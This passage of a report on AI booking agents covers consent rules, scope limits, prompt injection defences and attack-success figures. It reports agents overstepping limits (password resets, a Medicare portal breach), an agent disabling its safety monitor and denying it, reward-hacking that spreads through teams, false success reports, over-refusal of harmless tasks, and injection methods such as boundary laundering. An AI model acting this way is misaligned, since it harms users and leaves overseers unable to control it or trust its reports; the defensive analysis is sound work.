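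One successful purchase can't show how often the method works. This one also didn't test the hardest part of the Lisbon trip, because it involved a flight and no hotel. The payment was authorised before the airline issued the ticket, so a commercial version would need to release the money if ticketing failed. To book a whole trip, it would also need a plan for a traveller who has a valid ticket but no room.

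## When agents should ask, and when they overstep or misreport

In the November purchase, the user approved one flight at one price before the agent paid. Booking the whole Lisbon trip might take 60 steps, and an agent could ask about any of them. Each question takes some of the user's attention and delays the work until they answer, so an agent that asked at every step would save the user no effort. But any step it takes without asking may be one the user didn't want, such as buying two seats on Flight B.

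### Critical points

Microsoft trained Fara-7B to stop at critical points. Awadallah and colleagues define a critical point as a binding transaction or agreement for which the agent would need the user's permission to do one of three things:

- use personal or sensitive information, such as a name, an email address or payment details, to complete a transaction
- communicate in a way that people would expect of a human, for example by sending an email or applying for a job
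- do something that is hard to reverse

In a flight booking, the critical point comes after the agent finds the flight and before it checks out. The agent can compare flights freely, but it needs permission to complete the booking with the travellers' names and email addresses.

In the system that generated Fara-7B's training data, the orchestrator checks for a critical point after every action. If it finds one, this overrides every other entry in its ledger, and the browser agent has to stop even if the task is unfinished. The software disables every action except stopping, so the browser agent has to work out why it can't continue. Awadallah and colleagues believe this reasoning helps Fara-7B recognise critical points in new situations.

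Fara-7B's training data ends at critical points, so it contains no examples of what to do after the user approves an action such as a purchase. The orchestrator can also miss a critical point, because it relies on screenshots and a list of past actions. If a hotel's "Continue" button submits the booking, the orchestrator may detect this only afterwards.

### When a question is worth asking

Most steps are not critical points, and for those a simple rule compares the risk of going ahead with the cost of a question. Let p be the chance that the user would object to a step, L the cost of putting it right afterwards, and c the cost of asking. The agent should ask if

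```
p × L > c
```

Uncertainty about the user's wishes raises p. Reversibility affects L, which is close to zero for a booking with free cancellation and can equal the full price of a nonrefundable ticket.

The table applies the rule to five steps of the Lisbon trip, using invented probabilities and assuming that each question takes $2 worth of the user's time.

| Step | Chance of objection | Cost to put right | Expected loss | What the agent should do |
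|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read fares on the airline's site | 0% | $0 | $0 | Go ahead |
| Assume one double bed at Hotel X | 40% | $20 | $8 | Ask before booking |
| Send passport details to the airline | 5% | Hard to price | Unknown | Ask |
| Book Hotel X, free to cancel until Tuesday | 5% | $5 | $0.25 | Go ahead, by this rule alone |
| Pay for Flight A | 5% | $400 | $20 | Ask |

The agent can wait to ask about the beds, because its assumption does no harm until it books. It can include the question in the same message as the proposed flight, the hotel and the request to use the passport details, so that the user answers once.

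The rule and Fara-7B's definition give different results for Hotel X. Awadallah and colleagues count reserving a restaurant table as irreversible, so their orchestrator would presumably stop before booking a room, even one with free cancellation. The stricter approach is safer because p is the agent's own estimate. An agent that has lost track of the reception will estimate almost no chance that the user objects to Flight B, so under the rule it will go ahead. A booking system should therefore have a fixed list of steps that always need consent, and use the rule for everything else.

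### Approval without reading

A question protects the user only if the user reads it. If a is the share of unwanted steps that the user would notice and stop, then

```
value of asking = a × p × L - c
```

Asking the user to confirm the payment for Flight A costs $2 and prevents an expected loss of $18 if the user is careful and notices 90% of problems. If a stream of trivial questions has made the user so inattentive that they notice only 10%, the same question prevents an expected loss of $2, which only equals its cost. A 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, the company's public description of how its models should behave, advises against asking users to confirm trivial actions, since they may get used to approving everything. OpenAI offers this as a design principle and gives no measurements of how quickly it happens. A payment mandate doesn't solve the problem, because a signature proves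 that the user approved a purchase but not that they read its terms.

The wording of the question also matters. "Shall I complete the booking?" gives the user nothing to check. A useful request would state, for example, that Flight A lands on Thursday morning, costs $1,350 for two and has a $400 cancellation fee, and that Hotel X has one double bed and is free to cancel until Tuesday. The system should take these details from the checkout pages, since a worker's summary may omit one of them.

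To test how well an agent asks for consent, developers need to measure both how often it asks at steps that require consent and how often it asks unnecessarily. The second measure is needed because an agent that asked before every click would get a perfect score on the first. Even if an agent asks 95% of the time at each of three steps that require consent, about one trip in seven will include a step that nobody approved.

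### What developers ask of their models

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec requires an agent to work within a scope that it and the user both understand. The scope covers which goals the agent may pursue, what it may spend or access, and when it must pause for approval. The agent must ask for a wider scope rather than exceed it, even if exceeding it seems to be in the user's interest.

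OpenAI's example is close to the Lisbon trip. A user wants a business trip to London, with a hotel near Canary Wharf, and tells the assistant to book everything through a saved travel account. Before it starts, the assistant still says that it will assume non-stop flights, spend no more than $4,000 and finish within 24 hours, and asks for corrections. The user gave no budget, so the assistant had to propose one. Once the user approves, the assistant can make all the bookings without asking again, provided it finds a trip that fits.

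OpenAI recommends recording the scope in a form that software can check. With the field names from its example, the record for the Lisbon trip might be:

```
allowed_tools:      flight search, hotel search, booking
latest_time:        Friday 5 pm
max_cost:           2100
additional_details: land before 6 pm Thursday;
                    refundable hotel near the venue;
                    show me the trip before you book
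```

The agent must stop at the latest time unless the user confirms a new scope. Before the user raised the budget, `max_cost` would have been 2000, so the agent could not have bought Flight A with Hotel X for $2,040, even if it was sure the user would pay the extra $40.

OpenAI revised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, argues that models taking more consequential actions need to understand people's intentions as well as their specific instructions. One change concerns side effects, such as spending money or deleting files. The rule on controlling them moved from the "root" level, which no user or developer can override, to the "user" level, which a user can override with an explicit instruction. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news site's comparison of the two latest versions, reports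 that the model needs explicit and specific permission for side effects that burden the user much more than the request naturally implies, or that affect other people in ways that go beyond social norms. A $400 cancellation fee would probably need such permission.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz regrets that OpenAI moved the rule, but passes on an AI model's assessment that the move makes no practical difference, given what users could already permit. A bigger change for booking agents may be that the model should check with users who might not endorse their own request on reflection. In an example reported by 日本時事新聞, a user who once asked not to be allowed to order sweets on impulse now wants a chocolate cake. OpenAI says the model should ask whether the user means to make an exception, and considers it wrong to order the cake without comment or to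 refuse. If the Lisbon user suddenly chose Hotel Y, the agent should likewise ask whether they meant to give up the refund.

The 2026 version also instructs the model to distinguish what the user said from what the model inferred. An orchestrator should mark the same distinction in its ledger. If the ledger lists "refundable", which the user requested, and "one double bed", which is a guess, without labeling them differently, a later worker will treat both as the user's wishes.

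Anthropic's constitution, the corresponding document for its Claude models, puts more weight on character and less on rules, as Mowshowitz notes. In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to avoid long waits for human input, for example by working on something else or by making choices that are easy to reverse. Anthropic considers a pause most likely to be worthwhile just before a potentially destructive action. This trade-off is much like the one in the formula above, though Anthropic leaves more of the judgment to Claude.

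These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not fully comply. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives several reasons. Training may lag behind changes to the Model Spec, it may accidentally teach the wrong behaviour, and it can't cover every situation. A model may also do the right thing in training for the wrong reason, and so behave differently in a new situation.

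### How limits get lost on the way to a worker

A model that follows its instructions can still overstep if they omit a limit. Suppose the user asks for a refundable hotel and adds "show me the trip before you book". The orchestrator chooses Hotel X and tells the hotel worker to "secure Hotel X for three nights from Thursday". The worker takes "secure" to mean "book" and makes a reservation. It has followed its instructions, though the orchestrator may have meant only that it should check availability.

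Limits are easy to lose in this way because an orchestrator shortens the request for each worker and may drop a ban on booking as irrelevant to a worker that is only searching. When Magentic-One replans, it also clears its workers' contexts, which erases any limit that appeared only in an earlier instruction. The remedy is to attach the user's limits, word for word, to every instruction instead of relying on the orchestrator to repeat them.

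In the 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI makes the delegating agent responsible for ensuring that all its sub-agents, and any agents they use in turn, work within the same scope and obey later changes, including an order to stop. Mowshowitz reports that the 2026 version adds a note that the model should not get around restrictions through delegation or indirect action. For example, an orchestrator that may not pay without approval may not tell a worker to pay instead.

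However, not every worker needs the whole scope. A worker that searches for hotels doesn't need permission to spend $2,100. OpenAI compares its approach to the principle of least privilege in computer security, which gives each part of a system only the access it needs. For the Lisbon trip, the permissions could be as follows.

| Worker | Access | Spending limit |
|---|---|---|
| Flight search | Airline sites and search APIs | None allowed |
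| Hotel search | Hotel and booking sites | None allowed |
| Booking | Checkout pages for Flight A and Hotel X, and the travellers' details | $1,350 with the airline, $690 with the hotel |

The hotel worker that misunderstood "secure" would now have neither a payment token nor the guests' names, so it could not complete the reservation without making up a name. The software enforces this limit whether or not the model understands it. Narrow permissions are less effective at preventing mistakes by the booking worker, which could still book the right hotel for the wrong week. They also slow the work down, because a worker that needs more access has to ask the orchestrator, and perhaps the user, for it.

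Approvals can get distorted in the same way as limits. If the orchestrator reports that the user has agreed, the booking worker can't tell whether the user agreed to this trip, an earlier version or nothing at all. When an agent without the authority to grant an approval passes one on, Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to treat it as a report that someone approved, not as the approval itself. The software could save the user's reply with the exact trip they saw, and release the payment token only if the checkout page matches that trip.

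OpenAI combines several of these controls in dots, its always-on agents. Users can add custom rules, and a separate check runs before a dot acts, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026). Like Meta's Sentinel, a separate check can stop an action that the main agent wrongly classifies as permitted, but only if it has the user's original limits. A check given only "secure Hotel X" would probably allow the booking.

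### Agents that overstepped

While testing Magentic-One in 2024, Fourney and colleagues saw its agents take unauthorised steps. In one case, a configuration error prevented the agents from logging in to a test website. They kept trying until the site suspended the account, then attempted to reset its password. In other cases, agents accepted cookie notices and terms and conditions without involving a person. A few tried to recruit outside help by posting on social media, emailing textbook authors or drafting a freedom of information request to a government body. These attempts failed because the agents lacked the necessary tools or accounts, or because human observers stopped them.

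All of these steps could have helped with the task, and some would be harmless in another setting. A traveller might be glad if an agent accepted a hotel site's cookie notice, but resetting the password to their airline account could lock them out on the morning of the flight. Under the definition Microsoft later used for Fara-7B, accepting binding terms and emailing strangers would both be critical points.

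A more serious case happened outside a test in June 2026, when an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI did not tell the government until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The delay was also a failure, because the portal's operators can't investigate or repair a breach they don't know about.

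AsiaOne's *Altman unveils 'always-on' AI agent after OpenAI shelves model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI postponed the release of a new model in September 2026 because its own researchers had raised concerns. Reuters identified the model as GPT-6.1 Astra and, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. Customers never used the model because OpenAI found the problem before release, but the case suggests that newer models aren't automatically better at staying within limits.

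### Reports of work that nobody did

When a worker reports "Hotel X booked", the orchestrator can't tell from that report alone whether the worker booked the hotel, misread the page, stopped before the confirmation appeared and assumed the rest, or made up the result. False reports don't require an intent to deceive, since agents in Li's tests rarely noticed their duplicates and usually reported success.

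Training can encourage agents to report success falsely. The judges that selected Fara-7B's training examples approved some failed attempts, so the model probably learned from a few false claims of success. Reinforcement learning could make this worse by rewarding reports that convince a judge, even when they are false.

The orchestrator that Awadallah and colleagues used has a partial safeguard. After each action, it compares screenshots from before and after and decides whether the action explains the difference. If the worker reports that it selected Thursday but the calendar hasn't changed, the orchestrator can catch the error. A finished booking is harder to verify this way, because a page thanking the guest may appear before the hotel has accepted the reservation. The worker should return a confirmation number, and another program should use it to look up the booking with the hotel,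 since a worker that miscopies or invents a number doesn't create a reservation in the hotel's records.

Asking a worker agent what it did is a poor substitute for logging its actions. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). A booking system should therefore keep a log of each agent's actions that the agent can't edit, and use it to settle any disagreement.

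### How cheating spreads through a team

When one agent in a team falsely appears to succeed, the others can copy it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. The agents had to solve programming problems that each included a faulty test, which correct code always failed. They could honestly submit correct code or report the fault, or they could cheat by writing code designed to pass the faulty test, which their instructions forbade.

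Seven percent of agents running on the model gpt-5.6-luna cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code from the previous round, labelled "accepted" if it had passed the tests and "rejected" if not. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in this record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The effect varied widely among models.

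| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a teammate's accepted cheat. This may not hold for other Claude models or settings, since Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

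Cheating spread even when it was caught. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a cheat in the record, nearly always one marked as rejected. Vaid suggests that an "accepted" label may act as permission, which would explain why agents copied accepted cheats more often than rejected ones. Vaid also suggests that agents can learn how to cheat from the record, because even a rejected cheat contains code that passes the test.

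Warnings from honest agents worked better, provided they came before the system had accepted a cheat. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated when they received no warning, 12 when they received one and 2 when they received two. In another, 82% still cheated after a warning if the record showed the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% if the cheat had no label.

Cheating carried over to new problems, but mainly within one conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated. In networks of 256 agents, where no work was labelled, cheating spread between neighbours on the first problem, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second. Clearing a worker's context between tasks may therefore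 reduce cheating, although it would also erase any warnings the worker had received.

All the tasks involved programming, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the percentages don't apply directly to travel. But with a budget of $2,000, the Lisbon trip had no valid combination of flight and hotel, just as no correct program could pass the faulty test. If the orchestrator accepted only complete trips, a worker could succeed only by breaking a condition or misreporting one, for example by describing Hotel Y as refundable. If the orchestrator then put that report in a shared notebook as accepted, other workers might do the same. The orchestrator should accept "nothing fits" as a finished result, and replace rejected reports in the notebook with a short note on what was wrong.

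### Persistence, poor instructions or misaligned aims

These incidents have at least three possible explanations. The agent may be over-persistent, pursuing the user's goal past a limit that should have stopped it. The people who set the task may have specified it badly. Or the agent may be misaligned, meaning that training has given it goals or habits that conflict with what its developers and users want.

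Over-persistence fits the Magentic-One cases best. When the agents met an obstacle, they tried whatever might get them past it, and the password reset came only after repeated attempts to log in. Poor specification also contributed, because the system had no clear rule about when to give up and ask a person. A list of critical points would have covered most of these steps.

The way the task was specified also explains part of Vaid's results. One sentence in the team instructions, stating that code which passes the visible tests is accepted, was enough to start the cheating. Given that sentence and an empty record, 30 of 68 single agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents without the sentence. When the record included an admission that the test was faulty, copying fell from 86% to 44% for gpt-4.1, but only from 95% to 81% for gpt-5.6-luna. Yet every agent's instructions forbade the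 cheat, and Claude Opus 5.5 obeyed them under the same conditions. Better instructions would have reduced the cheating, but the remaining cheating depends on the model, and probably on its training.

The agent that removed its monitor is harder to explain. OpenAI described two cases in October in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken their safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The company suggested that this could be "benign" over-persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation. Persistence might explain the removal, if the agent saw the monitor as an obstacle, but it explains the denial less easily, because denying the removal didn't obviously advance the task. It is unclear from the denial alone whether the agent was deceiving its users or had lost track of its own actions, as agents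 with long contexts sometimes do.

An agent's account of its reasons is also weak evidence. Agents in Vaid's experiments often wrote that they had copied a cheat because the team had accepted it. Vaid notes that written reasoning can omit the real causes of a model's behaviour, and relies more on the experiments that changed only the label. The same method could help with booking agents. A developer could give an agent an impossible trip, state the limit clearly, and tell it that reporting failure is acceptable. If the agent stops overstepping, the original instructions were probably at fault, but if it still books Hotel Y and calls the room refundable, the developer has to examine the model itself.

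The old Model Spec listed misaligned goals and execution errors as separate risks, but the revised version combines them as failures that originate with the model. Mowshowitz would prefer to keep them separate. The remedies differ, since a clearer scope helps an agent that misunderstood its limits but may do little to stop one that understood them and went ahead anyway. Narrow permissions help in both cases, because a hotel worker with no payment token can't pay for a room, whatever its reasons for trying.

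## Hidden instructions in web pages and the defences against them

Even a worker with narrow permissions can read a page written to take control of it. Suppose one of Hotel X's 200 guest reviews on a booking site includes a paragraph addressed to AI agents. The worker might obey this paragraph, which a traveller would skip. This is called prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in material an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction.

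Prompt injection is possible because a foundation model receives the developer's rules, the orchestrator's instruction and the hotel's page as one sequence of text and images, and has to infer which parts are commands. A well-written booking database keeps commands and data separate, so it can store a review that contains a command without running it.

An attacker can target the agent without controlling the booking site. Anthropic points out that any page, embedded document, advertisement or script can carry malicious instructions, and that a browser agent can take many actions an attacker could exploit, from filling in forms to downloading files.

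### From one review to the whole trip

In an orchestrated system, the effect of the review can travel further than the worker that read it.

1. The hotel worker reads the review and copies part of it into its report.
2. The orchestrator reads the report, which looks like the work of its own team rather than of a stranger.
3. The orchestrator repeats the planted request in its instruction to the booking worker, which has the payment tokens and the travellers' passport details.
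4. The booking worker has never seen the hotel's page, so it can't tell that part of its instruction came from a guest review.

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) produced this failure with an orchestrator and two workers, one that read a database and one that sent messages. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address. The orchestrator included both the summary and the planted text in its instruction to the messaging worker, which sent the summary to Julie and also emailed it to the outside address. Each agent's defence against injection worked as designed. The messaging worker's defence protected it from hostile tool results, but the planted text arrived as an instruction from the orchestrator, which was its user.

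Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They prove that if agents can pass one tool's results on to another, any system with at least two agents and one source of untrusted text has some user request that will let that text shape an agent's plan.

An orchestrator that checked its workers' reports might catch some of these cases, but models don't always check. Anthropic published Claude Opus 5's system card, a report on the model's tests, with the model in July 2026. In it, a review by another Claude model noted preliminary evidence that Opus 5 can relay subagents' claims to users without verifying them.

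Orchestration can also help defend against hidden instructions. A single agent reads the hostile review in the same context window that holds the payment token. An orchestrated system can have one agent read the review and a different agent hold the token, and several of the defences below depend on that separation.

### Training models to resist

The most direct defence is to train the model to ignore planted instructions. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company does this for the agent in its browser, Atlas. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model as an attacker. The attacker writes an injection and sends it to a simulator, which runs the browser agent against it and returns the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker then revises the injection, repeating this process several times. OpenAI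 trains the browser agent on the attacks that worked.

In one attack found this way, the user's inbox contained a malicious email. When the user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, it instead sent the chief executive a resignation letter on the user's behalf.

Training the model to resist hidden instructions requires no change to the rest of the system, and it protects every agent that runs on the model. But it only makes attacks less likely to work, and the protection can be uneven. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test. However, Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that it got worse at resisting instructions in text that users paste in themselves, such as an email from a hotel. If the weakness extends to messages between agents, it would also affect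 workers when the orchestrator pastes another worker's report into their instructions.

Training can also make a model too cautious. In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks. The researchers suspect that the model associated the test environment with attacks, in which case it might refuse less often in ordinary use.

Developers often run workers on cheaper models, which may be worse at resisting hidden instructions. On a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version of that model, but 30.4% against Terra and 43.9% against Luna. A system with Sol as the orchestrator and Luna as the hotel worker would expose the more vulnerable model to the web. The gap may be closing, since *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*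 (Pogorelec, 2026) reports progress with the inexpensive Claude Haiku 5.5.

### Classifiers on pages and actions

A classifier is a separate model that labels its input, here as suspicious or harmless. Anthropic uses classifiers it calls probes to inspect the results of tool calls before the main model acts on them. Chrome's agent has a classifier that checks every page for injections while the main model works, and blocks actions based on content it flags.

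With Claude Opus 4.8, the probes cut the share of successful attacks from 7.03% to 2.09% in coding, but only from 7.14% to 5.11% when the model operated a computer's screen. Anthropic's "auto mode" adds a second classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls, so an attack has to get past one check on what the model reads and another on what it tries to do.

A classifier that looks for planted instructions can miss a planted falsehood. A false review saying that Hotel Y now offers free cancellation contains no instructions, but it could still lead the worker to recommend the wrong room. Classifiers also produce false alarms, and each one can block a legitimate booking. Attack rates don't measure these blocked bookings, so a developer would have to run the same classifiers on ordinary trips and count how many fail.

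In an orchestrated system, a classifier can check each worker's report as well as each page. The report may be harder to judge, because the worker has paraphrased the attacker's text.

### Keeping the planner away from the pages

CaMeL, a design published in 2025 by researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere, defends against attacks without relying on a model to recognise them. It builds on a pattern that the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023, in which one model plans and a second, quarantined model reads untrusted text but can't use tools that take actions.

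The planning model sees only the user's request and descriptions of the tools. It writes the whole plan as a program before anything reads a web page. For the Lisbon hotel, the program might be:

```
page = open_page("Hotel X")
room = quarantined_model(page, fields = [price, free_cancellation])
if room.free_cancellation and room.price <= 690:
    propose_to_user(room)
else:
    report("Hotel X does not fit")
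```

Ordinary software runs the program and records where each value came from. Before each tool call, it can also apply rules about the data, such as one that passport details may go only to the airline. A hostile review can reach the quarantined model and change `room.price`, but *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that the review can't send instructions back to the planner. It therefore can't add a line to the program that emails the passport details to someone.

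Under CaMeL, a hidden instruction can still affect which of the program's existing lines run. If the quarantined model wrongly reports free cancellation, the program proposes a non-refundable room. CaMeL therefore guarantees that the system follows its plan, but not that the information it acts on is true.

Peters-Gill and colleagues extended CaMeL to orchestrated systems. In their version, multi-CaMeL, the orchestrator sends each worker an instruction and a separate set of values:

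```
booking_worker(
    message   = "Book the room in the variables for three nights",
    variables = {"hotel": hotel, "price": price}
)
```

The worker's planner reads only the message, not the variables. The software rejects any message that depends on a tool's output, so text from a web page can be passed only in the variables.

To test this, the researchers divided the tools in an existing benchmark, AgentDojo, among specialised workers. One of the benchmark's four task groups covers travel, with separate workers for hotels, restaurants and rental cars. The table gives the share of 949 attacks that succeeded against each model.

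| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

All the attacks that got through CaMeL in individual agents were cases of boundary laundering. Even without CaMeL, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that it is immune, since stronger attacks in other tests have broken every leading model.

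They tested the defences on 112 industrial maintenance tasks. Using CaMeL in each agent reduced the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Most failures occurred because the system had committed to a plan before it saw any data. In some, a worker couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby ones, and the orchestrator's program continued. A hotel worker that returned Friday's price for a Thursday arrival would cause the same error.

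The guarantee also depends on the software that tracks where values come from. Multi-CaMeL inherits a known flaw from CaMeL, which can lose track of a value that depends on untrusted data only indirectly.

Browser agents are harder to protect this way because they normally look at the screen before each click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) have the planner write a plan with a branch for every state it expects. This is feasible because most interfaces have a predictable structure, even if their content changes. For the airline's date picker, the plan could cover an open calendar, a closed one and a cookie notice in the way. It would have no branch for an unexpected offer of seat upgrades.

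*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) describes a method that lets the agent see the page but replaces reviews, advertisements and other untrusted regions with labelled placeholders. An agent that has to click "Reserve" needs to know that there are reviews on the page, but not what they contain. The method depends on marking the right regions. According to *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026), rules that list trusted content are safer than rules that list untrusted content, because a missing rule then hides trusted content instead of letting an attack through.

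### A price and a date instead of prose

If an agent needs information from a masked region, it can ask a quarantined model, whose answer has to be a yes or no, a number, a date or a choice from a fixed list. The same restriction suits a worker's report to the orchestrator. For Hotel X, the report could be:

```
hotel:                   X     (from the orchestrator's list)
price:                   690
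free_cancellation_until: Tuesday
```

A price in whole dollars up to the budget has about 2,000 possible values, and a date within a year has 365. None of these values can contain an instruction to send the passport details somewhere, but a paragraph of prose can contain almost any instruction. Software can also reject a malformed value before the orchestrator reads it.

The values can still be false. An attacker who controls what the worker reads could make Hotel Y look refundable, and the travellers could lose the price of the room. But the loss is limited, and a check of the checkout page could prevent it.

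Keeping reports short conflicts with the advice to quote a fare's conditions word for word to help a checker find mistakes. A system can do both if the worker stores the exact wording where a quarantined checker or the user can read it, and sends only the values to the orchestrator. Unusual conditions are harder to handle. If Hotel X refunds the room but keeps a cleaning fee, a report with no field for the fee will omit it.

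### Limits on which sites may exchange data

Browsers' same-origin policy stops one website from reading another's data. An agent can inadvertently bypass it, because it can read the user's email in one tab and type into a form in another. Researchers at the University of Washington tested seven browsers with built-in agents in early 2026. In four of them, an injection on one page could make the agent reveal data from other sites, according to Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026).

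Google's design for Chrome restores some of the separation. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes two lists for each task, one of sites the agent may only read and one of sites where it may also click and type. A separate function that never sees web content decides whether a site is relevant enough to join a list. Because a web address can carry private data, Chrome also allows the model to write only addresses that are known and public. The first version had only the list of sites where the agent may click and type.

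These limits would stop instructions hidden in a hotel review from making the worker send the travellers' passport details to an unknown site, but not from making it book the wrong room on the same booking site. *SPIDES* (2026) criticises a similar system, SOP-Guard, on these grounds, because it asks the user to approve forbidden transfers but doesn't track whether untrusted text influenced a permitted one. Strict lists can also break legitimate bookings, for example when a hotel sends its guests to another company's site to pay.

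In an orchestrated system, giving each worker its own permissions has a similar effect, since neither the flight worker nor the hotel worker needs access to the user's email.

### A model that checks each action

Chrome's agent also has a "user alignment critic", a second model that checks each action the main model proposes and rejects any that don't serve the user's goal. It receives a description of the action but no raw web content, so instructions hidden in a page can't reach it directly. If it rejects an action, it sends the main model feedback for making a new plan. After repeated rejections, the main model can return control to the user.

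The critic should easily reject an attempt to open the user's bank account during a hotel search. It is less suited to catching a booking at Hotel Y, because the action looks like what the user asked for unless its description includes the cancellation terms. Parker acknowledges that the critic has less context than the main model, but argues that the critic's job is simpler. Google's account gives no figures for how many attacks the critic stops or how many legitimate actions it rejects.

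For the Lisbon trip, the critic would fit best between the orchestrator and the booking worker. Like any other checker, it should get the user's original request instead of the orchestrator's summary, which could also carry a planted instruction. Ordinary software could give it the details from the checkout page.

Chrome also asks for the user's consent before it completes a purchase, sends a message or signs in with a saved password. This can stop an attack that has passed every other check, if the user reads the request and a compromised worker didn't write it.

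### Attack rates measured in 2026

The most detailed figures for browser agents come from Anthropic's system card for Opus 5. Anthropic used 129 test environments, each with an injection the agent was certain to see, and allowed 10 attempts in each. It describes the test as adaptive, meaning that attackers refine their attacks in response to the model's behaviour. The table gives the results for models that reasoned before acting.

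| Model | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Environments breached | Successful attempts, auto mode | Environments breached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% | 1 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.7% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

A more capable model isn't necessarily more resistant, since Mythos 5 did far worse than Sonnet 5. The zeros also don't rule out a low rate of vulnerability, because a system vulnerable in 2% of such environments would still have about a 7% chance of getting through all 129 without a successful attack.

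Repeating an attack can make it more likely to succeed. According to VentureBeat's report on the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a single attack on the model operating a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In the same kind of test on Opus 5, with 14 scenarios and 200 attempts at each, attacks succeeded in only one scenario.

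Comparisons between companies' models are rarer. Gray Swan built its benchmark with the British and American government institutes for AI security and several developers. The benchmark uses 1,130 attacks from a public competition, chosen because they worked on several models, so they don't adapt to the model under test. An attacker had a 0.2% chance of success against Opus 5 with one attempt and a 2.0% chance within 15 attempts. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 3.1% and 20.0%. Anthropic, which makes Opus 5, reported these results. It tested its own models without additional safeguards and other companies' models through their public services, which may have had additional safeguards.

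The security company PromptArmor reports in *FrontierBreach* that its attacks succeed against leading models from every provider, including Gemini 4 Carbon. Its tests involve long office tasks rather than bookings, and the company has a commercial interest in showing that the risk remains.

### What a 1% rate means

In late 2025 Anthropic reported an attack success rate of about 1% for its browser extension. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* calls this a meaningful risk rather than a solved problem. The risk grows with repeated attempts. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker can also reach many people with one attempt each. If 100,000 agents read the same hostile review while booking trips, a 1% rate would mean about 1,000 hijacked trips.

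Attempts aren't independent, and an average can hide an attack that works very well. If Opus 5's average rate of 3.7% had applied equally in every environment, 10 attempts in each would have breached about 40 of the 129. They breached 11, and about 43% of the attempts in those 11 succeeded. An attacker who finds such a weakness doesn't need hundreds of attempts and can copy the attack to other pages.

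However, these rates apply only when an agent meets an attack. Anthropic also notes that real attackers usually don't know how their target works, and risk detection if they keep trying. If one trip in 1,000 involves a hostile page and 1% of attacks succeed, one trip in 100,000 is compromised. A single traveller may reasonably accept that risk, but a company that arranges ten million trips a year should expect about 100 successful attacks.

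### Solved in the model or contained by design

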